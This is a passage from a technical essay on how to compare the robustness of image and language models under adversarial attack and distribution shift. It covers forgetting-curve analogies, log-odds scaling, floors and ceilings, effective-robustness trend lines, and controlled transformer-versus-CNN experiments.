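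A follow-up, *Influence of degree of learning on rate of forgetting of tonal sequences* (Rivera-Lares, Baddeley and Della Sala, 2024), argues against measuring forgetting as a share of the starting level. Of ten items, one group remembers eight and later six, and another remembers four and later two. Both groups have forgotten two items, but the losses are 25% and 50%, entirely because the groups started at different levels. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that two items are the same amount of forgetting wherever a group starts, which is the point in dispute.

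Their statistical analysis compared log-odds rather than item counts, so it tested something closer to the fixed-shift model. In the eight-and-four example, the two losses are also equal in log-odds because the scores mirror each other around 50%. The evidence for equal forgetting is imprecise. In their first experiment, on short piano clips, the group that heard the clips twice lost 0.98 in log-odds over a day. The estimated difference between the groups had a margin from −0.31 to 0.84, wide enough to include a large effect of learning.

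Nickl and Bäuml (2023), in *To-be-forgotten information shows more relative forgetting over time than to-be-remembered information*, found both results in one experiment. They showed 120 people 20 nouns, each followed by an instruction to remember or forget it, and later asked for all of them. The gap in recall between the two kinds of word narrowed over a week, so people lost a larger number of the words they had been told to remember. But when they fitted curves to the scores, the relative rate of loss was higher for the words people had been told to forget. This difference was only just statistically significant, and scores for the weaker words may have been close to the floor, but a second experiment using recognition instead of recall gave a result in the same direction. They also report that Wixted returned to the question in 2022, fitted curves to several older studies, and found a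 lower relative rate of forgetting after more learning.

The memory evidence leans towards slower forgetting after more learning if forgetting is measured as a share of what was learned or by the horizontal test, and towards no difference if it is measured by the number of items forgotten. Anyone comparing two AI models has to choose between the same definitions, but it is easier to repeat an attack at many strengths than to test memory after many delays.

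### Comparing the attack needed for the same fall

Suppose the attack in the running example could change up to ten words per question, and a tester repeats it with other limits. The older model needs ten changed words to fall from 60% to 45%. The newer model falls to 60% at 16 changed words and to 45% at 30, so the same drop takes 14 further words. The newer model is therefore harder to degrade over that range, and rescaling the scores cannot reverse this. If it had reached 45% at 22 words, the drop would have taken only six further words, and the newer model would have been easier to degrade.

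This comparison doesn't require the tester to choose between the fixed-share and fixed-shift models. Loftus and Bamber (1990), in *Learning-Forgetting Independence, Unidimensional Memory Models, and Feature Models*, proved that curves are horizontally parallel exactly when performance P can be written as

P = m[g(O)e^(−T)]

where O is the degree of original learning, T is time, and m and g are any functions that always increase. For an attack, O becomes the clean score and T the attack strength in suitable units. If every extra unit of attack removes the same share of right answers, g(O) is the clean score itself and m leaves its input unchanged. If every extra unit lowers log-odds by the same amount, g(O) is the clean odds and m(x) = x/(1 + x), which converts odds back into a score. Both fit the formula, so equally robust models would give horizontally parallel curves in either case.

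The weak point is the phrase "every extra unit". Bogartz, another psychologist in the dispute, replaced T in the formula with f(T), which lets equal intervals of time have unequal effects. In his best fit to one dataset, delays of 3, 9, 18 and 27 seconds counted as 1, 1.8, 2.0 and 2.1 units, so the last 18 seconds added only 0.3 units. Similarly, the first few words changed in an attack may cause most of the damage. The newer model's fall from 60% to 45% in the example would then come only from the later, weaker changes, and the model would look more robust than it is.

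Bogartz's definition of equal forgetting requires only that some scale exist on which each delay lowers every group by the same amount. The double-cancellation check can rule out such a scale, whatever units one uses for attack strength. But the definition is easy to satisfy with few data points. Wixted used a random search to find three other formulas that fitted the same dataset just as well, with different implications for whether learning affects forgetting.

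Slamecka's objection about age also applies to models. A newer model whose score falls to 60% under attack may differ from an older model that scores 60% without one. The newer model's remaining correct answers may be its most robust, while the older model's still include some that changing one word would make wrong. Loftus and Bamber compare a system that a single number can describe to a person on a ladder, who has to come down the way they went up. They compare a more complicated system to a person on a mountain, who can come down by another path. If the curves are not horizontally parallel, and the units of attack are sound, then at least one of the models is too complicated for a single number to describe.

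This comparison also requires the two models' scores to overlap. If an attack never takes the newer model below 72%, its effect can't be compared in this way with any attack's effect on a model that starts at 60%. Loftus also warns that curves flatten near the floor, where a small error in the score becomes a large error in the horizontal distance. Two attack strengths are enough for a crude check of whether the curves are parallel, but Wixted considers three or even four points probably too few to establish a curve's mathematical form.

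### Floors and guessing

A strong enough attack reduces every model's score to zero, as one attack did to the image classifiers ResNet-50 and DeiT-S. Each model's absolute drop then equals its clean score, so the model that scored higher without the attack appears more fragile. The relative drop is 100% for both, and the log-odds drop is infinite. A tester can learn only that both models fail at that attack strength.

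A floor effect is easier to miss when only some of a group score zero. In Rivera-Lares and colleagues' first experiment on sentences, 9 of the 20 people who had seen the sentences only twice recalled nothing after a week. They had nothing left to forget, so their group's forgetting may have looked slower than it was. In later experiments, the team cut the longest delay to three days, which raised the scores of the groups that had studied more. Researchers comparing models can similarly weaken an attack until both models keep some of their correct answers.

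On a multiple-choice test the floor is usually above zero. With four options, a model that guesses every time gets about 25% right, so the part of its score that an attack can remove is the part above 25%. The usual correction rescales the score so that guessing counts as zero:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (100% − chance)

The correction can reverse a ranking by relative drop, as in this invented pair of models on a four-option test.

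| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 50% | 80% |
| Attacked score | 40% | 62% |
| Relative drop | 20% | 22.5% |
| Corrected clean score | 33.3% | 73.3% |
| Corrected attacked score | 20% | 49.3% |
| Relative drop after correction | 40% | 32.7% |

The older model looks slightly more robust before the correction, but the newer one does afterwards, because guessing alone would earn half of the older model's clean score. The correction always enlarges the relative drop more for the model that starts nearer to chance, so it can only favor the model with the higher baseline when relative drops are compared. It doesn't change a ranking by points lost, since it multiplies both drops by the same number. Wixted's measure, which is based on the items that will eventually be forgotten, works the same way but uses the lasting level of recall in place of chance.

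The formula assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer picks evenly among the options. An attack that steers a model towards a particular wrong option can push its score well below 25%, and the floor for that kind of attack is zero.

### Ceilings

When scores are at ceiling, differences in ability stay hidden until something lowers the scores. Wixted gives the example of people who recognise faces perfectly even after a long delay. Their memories may have weakened throughout the delay without affecting their scores.

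Suppose one model has log-odds of 4 on an easy test and another has log-odds of 6. Their clean scores are 98.2% and 99.75%, a difference of three or four questions in a test of 200, which a reader would probably ignore. An attack then lowers both log-odds by 4. The scores fall to 50% and 88%, so the first model loses 48 points and the second loses 12. The attack had the same effect on both models on the log-odds scale. The drops differ because the models differed in ability, which the clean test was too easy to show, but a reader could mistake this for a large difference in robustness. A harder clean test would have revealed the gap in ability beforehand.

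### Baselines that are too high

A clean score can overstate what a model can do without an attack, although the discussion so far has treated it as accurate. When the score is inflated, part of the apparent loss under attack is not a real loss of ability.

One cause of such a fall is selection. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, all of which would get 88% right in the long run, and tests each on 500 questions. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 90% on average, and the developer releases that version and publishes its score. On a new set of questions, the same version would probably score about 88%. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If the newer model in the running example had been chosen this way and attacked on new questions, about 2 of its 18 lost points would be due to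 the selection and not to the attack.

How much of this surplus disappears depends on where the luck came from. If the random choice of words raised the score, that gain goes away the next time the model runs, with or without an attack. If the winning version happened to suit those 500 questions, some of its advantage may survive when an attacker alters them. In either case, a tester can avoid most of the problem by choosing the model first, then measuring its clean score on fresh questions and using that score as the baseline.

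The other cause is contamination, where a model has seen test questions during training. Language models learn from very large collections of text, which can include published tests. A given test has had more time to enter a newer model's training text, so contamination can raise that model's baseline more than its predecessor's.

Memorisation can make the measured drop larger or smaller. Suppose that the newer model can work out 75% of the questions and has memorised the answers to 60%, spread evenly. Of every 25 questions it can't work out, it answers 15 from memory, which gives it a clean score of 90%. If an attacker rewrites the questions so thoroughly that the model no longer recalls the memorised answers, and the score falls to 72%, then 15 of the 18 lost points come from lost memorisation and only 3 from a reduced ability to work out answers.

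If the attacker instead adds distracting text without changing the original wording, memorised answers may survive. Suppose the distraction cuts the number of questions the model can work out from 75 to 50 out of 100. The model still answers 30 of the other 50 from memory, so its score falls from 90% to 80%. On questions it had never seen, its score would fall from 75% to 50%, a loss of 25 points instead of 10.

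A clean score on new questions of the same kind reveals both errors, if the new questions are no harder than the old ones. Researchers can check the difficulty by giving both sets to a model trained before the original test was published. That model can't have memorised either set, so if it scores the same on both, a gap between the newer model's scores on the two sets is probably due to contamination.

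## Trend lines across many models

A tester can measure how far other models fall instead of assuming a rule for how far a model should fall from 90%. Taori and colleagues did this with 204 image classifiers, which sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a standard labelled collection. They tested the classifiers in 213 conditions and used the ordinary ones to estimate the score to expect under changed conditions from a model with a given clean score. Effective robustness relies on this estimate.

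### Fitting the line

The calculation needs two tests that cover the same categories, one clean and one changed. The reference group consists of 78 standard models, which learned only from ImageNet's usual training pictures and whose developers did nothing special to make them robust. Each model becomes a point on a chart, with its clean score on the horizontal axis and its changed score on the vertical one. Both axes show log-odds, because Taori and colleagues found that this scale gave the best straight-line fits. With C for the clean score and A for the changed score, both as fractions, a regression finds the slope w and intercept b of the line closest to the points:

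ln(A / (1 − A)) = w × ln(C / (1 − C)) + b

Reading the line at a model's clean score, and converting the result from log-odds back to a percentage, gives the expected score β(C). Then

effective robustness = A − β(C)

The fixed-shift model is the special case in which w equals 1. If w is below 1, models with higher baselines lose more log-odds. The regression estimates how much more, so a tester no longer has to assume how the damage depends on the baseline.

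The scale problem partly remains, because effective robustness is a difference in percentage points. Three points above the line at 50% may not be the same achievement as three points above it at 95%. But a model above a given line stays above it on any scale that preserves the order of scores.

Taori and colleagues use two hypothetical models to explain why they treat clean accuracy as a confounder. Under distribution shift, the first model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and the second's from 90% to 76%. They want to call the first model more robust because it lost 5 points and the second lost 14. The second still scores one point higher after the shift, but only because its clean accuracy was higher.

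This is an easy case, because the first model also loses less as a share of its score and in log-odds. The running example is harder, and a line could help there. Suppose the reference models gave a line in log-odds with a slope of 0.6 and an intercept of −0.5. The older model, which starts at 60%, should then fall to about 44%, and the newer one, which starts at 90%, to about 69%. The older model's actual score of 45% is 1 point above expectation, and the newer model's 72% is 3 points above.

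### Relative robustness

A model can lie above the line and still be a poor choice. Some training methods lower the clean score so much that the expected changed score falls further than the actual one. The model then lies above the line even though it does worse on both tests. Taori and colleagues therefore count a modification as useful only if it both puts the model above the line and raises the changed score. They call the number of points it adds to the changed score its relative robustness.

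Adversarial training, which trains a model on images that an attack has already altered, failed this test on video. The test set, ImageNet-Vid-Robust, groups video frames that look almost identical to a person. The clean score is a model's accuracy on one frame from each group, and the changed score counts a group as correct only if the model gets every frame in it right. Adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points above the trend line, so they were much steadier from frame to frame than expected from their clean scores. The adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 averaged 4.3 points above the line, but their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points, which means their changed scores were on average 8.5 points lower than the plain ResNet-50's.

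Relative robustness works well for evaluating a single modification to a known starting model. When it is used to compare two model generations, it is just the difference between their scores under attack, regardless of what caused that difference.

### What the image classifiers had in common

The line fitted well for several kinds of natural change. A common measure of fit is r², the share of the variation in the changed scores that the line explains. r² rounded to 1.00 for ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers gathered by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. It was 0.95 for ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied scenes, and 0.83 for a set of video frames whose categories match ImageNet's less closely.

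The reference models range from AlexNet to EfficientNet, a family of networks from 2019, so a close fit means that very different designs lie near one line. Taori and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture does not substantially improve robustness beyond what the higher clean score predicts. For example, ResNet-50's clean score is almost 20 points higher than AlexNet's, but on ImageNetV2 both models are just below the line, AlexNet by 0.3 points and ResNet-50 by 0.8.

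This is good evidence that newer designs brought no extra resistance to this kind of change. Architecture may still affect the changed score, because a better design could raise the clean and changed scores together, and all of that gain counts as accuracy under this method. The 78 models also did not share a single training recipe.

Most of the exceptions at high accuracy were trained on far more data. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 categories was 2.1 points above the ImageNetV2 line, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures were about 1.5 points above it. More data did not always help, since a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million Google images was 0.2 points below the line. Taori and colleagues also trained models on as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet, and their scores fell along the line.

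### The choice of clean test

A clean test is a fair baseline only if it suits all the models equally, which is doubtful when they were trained on different data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that changing the clean test can reverse the conclusion about which models are more robust. It compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned pictures. CLIP models learn to match pictures with text and can then classify a picture by choosing the category name that fits it best.

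Both groups of models were tested on the same changed test set, ImageNetV2. With ImageNet as the clean test, the caption-trained models' line was generally higher, so they seemed more robust. When Shi and colleagues drew the clean test from YFCC instead, the ImageNet models' line was mostly higher, even though the models and their ImageNetV2 scores were the same. Each group did worse on the clean test drawn from the other group's data, which lowered its expected ImageNetV2 score and made its actual score look better by comparison.

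Their remedy is to use one clean test for each source of training data and fit a plane instead of a line:

ln(A / (1 − A)) = w₁ × ln(C₁ / (1 − C₁)) + w₂ × ln(C₂ / (1 − C₂)) + b

Here C₁ and C₂ are the model's scores on the two clean tests. With both tests included, most of the apparent advantage of caption-trained models disappeared. Fourteen models trained on LAION, another captioned collection, averaged 6.0 points of effective robustness when ImageNet was the only clean test and 0.0 when both were used. The plane also predicted scores much better, with r² rising from 0.22 to 0.98 on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions.

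This may not prove that the caption-trained models had no advantage. If LAION contains many drawings and paintings, a clean test drawn from it partly measures the ability to recognise them, so controlling for that score removes some of the gain being measured. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that tests like ImageNet-R may no longer count as unfamiliar for models trained on so much data. Someone who needs a model to recognise drawings will care about its score on the changed test, wherever the ability came from.

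Comparing generations with the method requires full knowledge of each model's training data. A developer can do this for its own releases, but outsiders usually cannot.

### Where the line bends or runs out

On some tests, no single line fits all the models. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that the results bend sharply at ResNet-50's own clean score, so they had to fit a separate line on each side. Models with lower clean scores did little better than guessing among the test's 200 categories, while above the bend, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose quickly with clean score.

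A test built from one generation's failures therefore understates that generation's robustness and exaggerates the next one's improvement. Something similar happened with SWAG, a commonsense language test whose creators had filtered it against existing models. According to Taori and colleagues, the best model scored 59% when the test came out, and a new language model, BERT, scored 86% two months later. An attacker who collects prompts that defeat an older model and reuses them on its successor creates the same kind of test.

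Shi and colleagues mention other exceptions, including some kinds of image corruption where the linear pattern fails and cases where models with higher scores on clean data tend to do worse under changed conditions.

Even when the trend is a straight line, its reliability depends on the range of models used to fit it. In the running example, suppose all the reference models had clean scores between 50% and 70%. A line with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.7 might fit them about as well as the earlier line, since the two differ by at most 5 points in that range.

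| | Older model (60% to 45%) | Newer model (90% to 72%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score, slope 0.6 | 44% | 69% |
| Effective robustness | +1 point | +3 points |
| Expected score, slope 1 | 43% | 82% |
| Effective robustness | +2 points | −10 points |

The older model's result hardly changes, but the newer one goes from slightly better than expected to much worse. A new generation is especially likely to have this problem, because developers release it when it beats earlier models. Waiting until other models reach 90% would solve the problem but delay the answer.

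### Effective robustness during fine-tuning

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) found in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* that effective robustness depends on when during training it is measured, which implies that it is not a property of a network's design alone. They took networks already trained on a large collection of images, trained them further on the categories of the final test (fine-tuning), and measured both scores after every pass through the data.

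Effective robustness rose, peaked in the middle of fine-tuning and then declined. For networks pre-trained on Google's 300 million images, it had disappeared on ImageNetV2 by the end of training. Their ImageNetV2 scores had kept rising, but their clean scores had risen enough that the trend line predicted them. On ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, the same networks were still above the trend line when training finished. Networks that started from random weights never rose significantly above it.

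Larger networks reached higher peaks in effective robustness during fine-tuning, which is some evidence that design or size matters, but a buyer receives the finished model rather than the one at the peak. Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways of keeping the advantage at high accuracy, and none worked. Two releases with the same architecture could therefore differ in effective robustness simply because one developer stopped fine-tuning sooner.

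The study also offers a clue to why the lines exist. Earlier theoretical work had derived them from the assumption that models make similar predictions, each getting mostly the same items right. The robust networks violated this assumption at their peak, correctly classifying 10% of the images that every model in the reference collection got wrong.

### Do deliberate attacks follow a line?

Taori and colleagues included four attacks by projected gradient descent (PGD) among their 213 conditions. PGD changes an image's pixels in many small steps, each chosen to increase the model's error, while keeping the total change under a fixed limit. Taori and colleagues fitted a line predicting the standard models' attacked scores from their clean scores, and used it to calculate effective robustness under attack. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness under attack had almost no correlation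 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (a correlation of −0.05).

The individual scores in the paper's appendix suggest that the trend line is a poor guide. The table gives clean scores and averages over the four attacks, rounded to whole numbers.

| Network | Clean score | Attacked score |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 57% | 24% |
| VGG-16 | 72% | 20% |
| VGG-16 with batch normalisation | 73% | 16% |
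| ResNet-50 | 76% | 21% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77% | 31% |
| ResNet-50 trained on noisy images | 73% | 44% |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 58% | 56% |

The first five are standard models, and their attacked scores don't rise steadily with their clean scores. ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0 have clean scores within a point of each other, but their attacked scores differ by about 10 points. AlexNet's clean score is almost 20 points below ResNet-50's, but its attacked score is 3 points higher. Taori and colleagues ran most of the attacks on only a tenth of the test images, so a one-point gap could be due to chance, but a 3-point gap probably isn't.

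AlexNet and ResNet-50 therefore swap order between clean and attacked images, which they did not do on corrupted photographs. No change of scale can remove this reversal, so ResNet-50 does lose more than AlexNet under these four attacks, unlike under noise and fog.

The cause is harder to establish. The models in the last two rows of the table have the same architecture as ResNet-50 but score at least twice as high under attack, so changes in training can outweigh the whole difference between AlexNet and ResNet-50. The VGG networks provide weak evidence that architecture also has an effect. They come in four sizes, each with and without batch normalisation, a kind of layer that rescales the signals inside a network. At every size, the version with batch normalisation scored between 1 and 2 points higher on clean images and about 4 points lower under attack. All eight networks were within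 0.4 points of the ImageNetV2 line. A design change can thus make a network easier to attack while barely changing its effective robustness to new photographs, so a line from one kind of test cannot replace a line from the other.

A tester also can't easily build a trend line for attacks from published results. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* that papers on attacks against object detectors, which find and label the things in a picture, use different models, data, measures and limits on the number of attempts, so their results can't be compared fairly.

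### Changing the attack changes the ranking

The result depends heavily on the attack, even when one team tests every model in the same way. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) measured nine qualities of 326 image classifiers. It expressed robustness to attack as a retention rate, the share of its clean accuracy that a model keeps. The main test combined PGD with a simpler attack that changes the image in a single step. As a check, the paper repeated the measurement with AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, one of which doesn't need access to the model's internal calculations.

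The average share kept fell from 0.20 to 0.04. The order of the models also changed, with a rank correlation of 0.64 between the two sets of results (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). In an overall ranking that combined all nine qualities, using AutoAttack replaced all of the top five models with adversarially trained ones.

Hesse and colleagues compared 19 networks with versions trained using A1, a long training recipe that combines several standard improvements. They made the same kind of comparison for 11 adversarially trained networks.

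| Training | Share kept, main test | Share kept, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary versions of the 19 networks | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| A1 recipe | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary versions of the 11 networks | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial training | 0.52 | 0.68 |

The A1 recipe looks almost as good as adversarial training on the main test, but nearly all of its benefit disappears under AutoAttack. If a developer had adopted the recipe between two generations, the main test would have shown a large robustness gain and AutoAttack almost none. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the recipe moves a network's decision boundaries further away from the images. It may instead make the network harder for simple attacks to search without making it much harder to fool, which would fit the AutoAttack results better.

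The adversarially trained networks kept more of their accuracy under AutoAttack than on the main test, so AutoAttack as used here can't simply be a stronger version of the same test and must differ in other settings, perhaps in how far it may change an image.

Hesse and colleagues prefer their main test because almost every ordinary model scores close to the minimum under AutoAttack. This is a fair objection to AutoAttack, but a high score against a weak attack may only mean that the attack searched poorly. Running a strong attack with a smaller limit on the changes would address both concerns. Hesse and colleagues also report that almost all their broader conclusions, such as the benefit of adversarial training, held under both tests.

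Hesse and colleagues also compared architectures by matching 46 convolutional networks with 46 transformers of similar size. Both groups averaged 81% on clean images, which removes the baseline problem. The transformers kept more of their accuracy under attack on average (0.20 against 0.11), but the difference was not statistically significant, and Hesse and colleagues warn that they had less control over other variables here than in their other comparisons. Their appendix also lists the same two averages for AutoAttack, which may be a copying error, since AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of most ordinary models to almost zero. The comparison is therefore weak evidence either way.

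### The clean accuracy that robust training costs

Adversarial training reverses the usual situation, because the more robust model tends to start from a lower clean score. Bunzel measured this gap for 186 robustly trained models in four combinations of dataset and attack limit. Their clean scores averaged 7.7 to 29.5 points below that of the best ordinary model on the same dataset, depending on the combination.

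Much of that gap comes from the choice of comparison. The best ordinary model often has a different architecture, so Bunzel also compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same design, which reduced the average gaps to between 3.5 and 17.5 points. For about half the models, there was no published ordinary score for the exact design, so Bunzel used a related network instead. With only exact matches, the gaps were between 4.0 and 14.0 points. Only two robust models had higher clean scores than their counterparts, both by about 0.4 points.

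In the ImageNet results, where every match was exact, the robust models averaged 73.1% on clean images and 46.7% under AutoAttack. Their ordinary counterparts scored 8.5 points higher on clean images. If an ordinary model got nothing right under attack, a buyer would get more right answers overall from the average robust model only if attacks made up more than about 15% of inputs.

### Using trend lines for language models

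Andreassen and colleagues cite earlier work that found a similar linear trend in text, for question-answering systems on new versions of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. Those versions used fresh questions and passages, however, and the image results give little reason to expect that a trend on fresh data would also hold for deliberate attacks.

To apply the method to two generations of language models under attack, a tester would need many reference models, some as capable as the newer generation, and would have to attack them all equally hard. Repeating an adaptive attack for dozens of models would be expensive. The tester would also need clean tests that suit every model's training data, which developers often keep private.

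Jailbreaks add a mathematical problem, because a well-trained model may have a baseline of zero, which means it fulfils none of a test's few hundred forbidden requests when a user simply asks. The log-odds of zero are minus infinity, so the tester can't plot such a model. Adding a small constant to every count makes the log-odds finite, but the choice of constant then affects how much success the trend line predicts for the attacker. A larger set of requests, including milder ones that models sometimes fulfil, would give a measurable baseline.

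## Experiments that hold training constant

A trend line can show that a newer model loses more under attack than its clean score predicts, but to find the cause, researchers need to change the architecture while keeping the training, network size and attacker's effort the same. Repeating the training runs also helps, because two runs that differ only in their random seed can produce different scores.

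Keeping the training recipe constant is difficult because a recipe that suits one design may work very badly for another. Researchers ran into this problem in 2021 when they compared two kinds of image classifier.

### Transformers and convolutional networks under attack

A convolutional network slides small filters over an image, so its early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and uses self-attention to relate every patch to every other one. Soon after vision transformers appeared, several papers reported that they were much more robust than convolutional networks. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021), Bai, Mei and colleagues objected that these papers had compared networks of different sizes with different training. A typical comparison was between ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, and a transformer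 with about 86 million.

Bai and colleagues chose a smaller transformer, DeiT-S, with about 22 million parameters. They trained DeiT-S and ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs, or passes through the training images, and got clean scores of 76.8% and 76.9%. Under AutoAttack with a very small limit on pixel changes, DeiT-S scored 22.1% and ResNet-50 17.8%. Both networks scored zero at the limit researchers normally use, which is about 16 times larger, so Bai and colleagues trained both adversarially before comparing them at that limit.

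No single recipe worked well for both networks, so each kept a version of its own recipe. DeiT-S normally learns from heavily augmented images, which the training software has randomly distorted or mixed. Adding adversarial training made these images too hard to learn from, and DeiT-S scored only about 4% under a short PGD attack. Phasing in the augmentation over the first ten epochs raised that to about 44%. ResNet-50's recipe also trained DeiT-S successfully, but left it 6.6 points lower on clean images and 8.4 points lower under a longer PGD attack. The optimizer from DeiT-S's recipe made ResNet-50's adversarial training collapse.

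ResNet-50 was clearly weaker at first. Bai and colleagues then replaced its activation function, the formula a network applies to values between layers. ResNet-50 normally uses ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and has a sharp corner at zero, while DeiT-S uses GELU, a smooth curve of similar shape.

| After adversarial training | Clean score | Score under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.8% | 26.4% |
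| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.4% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S with GELU | 66.5% | 35.5% |

Changing only the activation function closed the gap. Bai and colleagues count the activation function as part of the transformer's training recipe, but it is part of the network's design. The result therefore shows that a convolutional network can match this transformer under AutoAttack without self-attention, but not that training explained the gap.

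Training does explain the result of the other attack Bai and colleagues used, which pastes up to four textured patches over as much as a tenth of the image. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S scored 47.7% under this attack and ResNet-50 scored 19.7%, but only DeiT-S had been trained on augmented images. When they trained ResNet-50 with CutMix, an augmentation that pastes part of one training photograph into another, its score rose to 49.1%. Adding a second augmentation raised it to 52.4%.

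The two networks had nearly the same size and clean score throughout. A tester who matched only those two measures would have attributed a 28-point advantage to the architecture, when it came from the training images.

### Corrupted and unusual images

DeiT-S still outperformed ResNet-50 in tests without adversarial attacks. Bai and colleagues tested both networks on ImageNet-C, the set of corrupted photographs, on ImageNet-A, and on Stylized-ImageNet, where objects keep their shape but not their normal texture. They trained ResNet-50 with several recipes, including the one used for DeiT-S.

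| | Clean score | mCE on ImageNet-C (lower is better) | ImageNet-A | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 76.9% | 57.9 | 3.2% | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, DeiT-S's recipe | 76.3% | 55.6 | 4.5% | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7% | 52.3 | 6.3% | 10.8% |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 48.0 | 12.2% | 13.0% |

A better training recipe narrowed the gap on ImageNet-C from 9.9 points of mCE to 4.3. The ImageNet-A results are less trustworthy because, unlike the other two tests, ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

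Two further experiments suggested that the transformer's advantage came from its architecture. In the first, Bai and colleagues used distillation, which trains one network to imitate another's outputs. A ResNet-50 distilled from DeiT-S still had an mCE of 54.2, while a DeiT-S distilled from ResNet-50 had 49.3, much better than its teacher's 55.6. In the second, they fed the output of a small convolutional network into a small transformer. This hybrid was about the same size as the other two networks and beat ResNet-50 by 2.5 points on Stylized-ImageNet, but did worse than DeiT-S. Bai and colleagues concluded that self-attention-like architecture was the key to the transformer's lead on these images.

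### Is self-attention the cause?

A transformer differs from ResNet-50 in more than self-attention. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) tested some of the other differences. The team, which shared two members with the earlier one, trained all its main models with DeiT-S's standard 300-epoch recipe and kept the amount of computation similar. They gave convolutional networks three features inspired by transformers: a first layer that cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, much larger filters, and fewer activation and normalisation layers.

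All four ResNet variants tried this way outperformed DeiT-S on all four robustness tests. The variant below had almost the same clean score as DeiT-S.

| | Clean score | mCE on ImageNet-C (lower is better) | Sketches of objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 42.8 | 29.1% |
| ResNet variant before the changes | 79.6% | 49.0 | 29.5% |
| ResNet variant after the changes | 79.9% | 41.6 | 32.8% |

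Architecture therefore affected robustness to corruption, but self-attention wasn't necessary. In another variant, cutting the image into patches produced a crossing: clean accuracy fell from 80.0% to 77.9%, but mean corruption error (mCE, where lower is better) improved from 47.7 to 42.5.

The evidence that the new networks are more robust than DeiT-S is weaker than the evidence that they are as robust. Wang and colleagues chose filter sizes and layer positions after trying many combinations, and they report scores for those combinations on the same robustness tests they used for the final comparison. DeiT-S had no such search. This selection might explain the new networks' lead of only 0.5 to 1.9 points of mCE on ImageNet-C, but it is less likely to explain their lead of at least 3.7 points on sketches.

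Later comparisons of many published models give mixed results. Hesse and colleagues report no significant difference under attack across 46 pairs of convolutional networks and transformers. On corrupted images, however, the transformers kept 69% of their clean accuracy and the convolutional networks 62%. On drawings, silhouettes and other unfamiliar styles, the shares were 62% and 54%. Both differences were statistically significant. The convolutional networks were all from 2020 or later and close in size to the transformers they were paired with, but the paired models did not share training recipes.

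That omission matters because training recipes had larger effects in the same study. With the A1 recipe, 19 networks kept only 6% of their accuracy on corrupted images, down from 50%, while their clean accuracy was almost the same. This drop is hard to reconcile with Bai and colleagues' finding that most augmentations helped ResNet-50 on corrupted images, so it may partly reflect how the networks were tested. If the drop is real, it is about six times as large as the gap between transformers and convolutional networks.

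*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) reports no reliable difference between convolutional networks and transformers on another unusual test, recognising objects from scattered fragments. Among models trained only on ImageNet, convolutional networks averaged 32.5% and transformers 31.2%. These models shared a training dataset, but their training recipes and sizes could still differ.

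Published transformers tend to hold up better on corrupted photographs, though Wang and colleagues' work shows that convolutional networks need not be worse. Comparing two families of network is too coarse to identify which feature accounts for the difference.

### Ranking 1,174 models with and without noise

Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, looked for the effects of single design choices. They tested 1,174 published image classifiers with and without Gaussian noise, a random change to every pixel, and compared pairs of models that shared a training recipe but differed in one respect, such as patch size. To allow for different clean scores, they used the rank difference:

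rank difference = rank under noise − rank on clean images

The best model has rank 1, so a model that moves from 50th to 20th place has a rank difference of −30. Kim and colleagues treat more negative values as a sign of greater robustness.

The measure has a real advantage. A model gains a place only by overtaking another, and no rescaling of accuracy can remove such a crossing. Kim and colleagues justify the measure by assuming that accuracy falls in a nearly straight line as noise increases. Suppose that model 1 starts at p₁ and loses ρ₁ points per unit of noise, and model 2 starts higher, at p₂, but loses more per unit, ρ₂. Model 1 overtakes when

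noise = (p₂ − p₁) / (ρ₂ − ρ₁)

A model's rank difference is then the number of models that overtake it minus the number that it overtakes.

The rank difference does not measure the size of the loss. One transformer with 32-pixel patches fell from 74.9% to 58.4%, a loss of 16.5 points, yet rose 506 places. A larger transformer fell from 87.1% to 76.2%, a loss of 10.9 points, and dropped two places. The larger one had started in 59th place, so it could have risen at most 58 places.

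The result also depends on how many other models have similar scores. Models with clean scores of 80.2% and 81.4% are 127 places apart, while models with scores of 73.7% and 74.9%, about the same gap, are only 26 places apart. If researchers had published more models of one kind, every rank difference could change even though the existing models stayed the same.

Kim and colleagues say they infer robustness only from comparisons within pairs, not from a single model's rank difference. But these two transformers, which were trained on the same data with the same recipe, show that the problem can also affect a pair that starts from different baselines.

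| | Patches of 16 pixels | Patches of 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|
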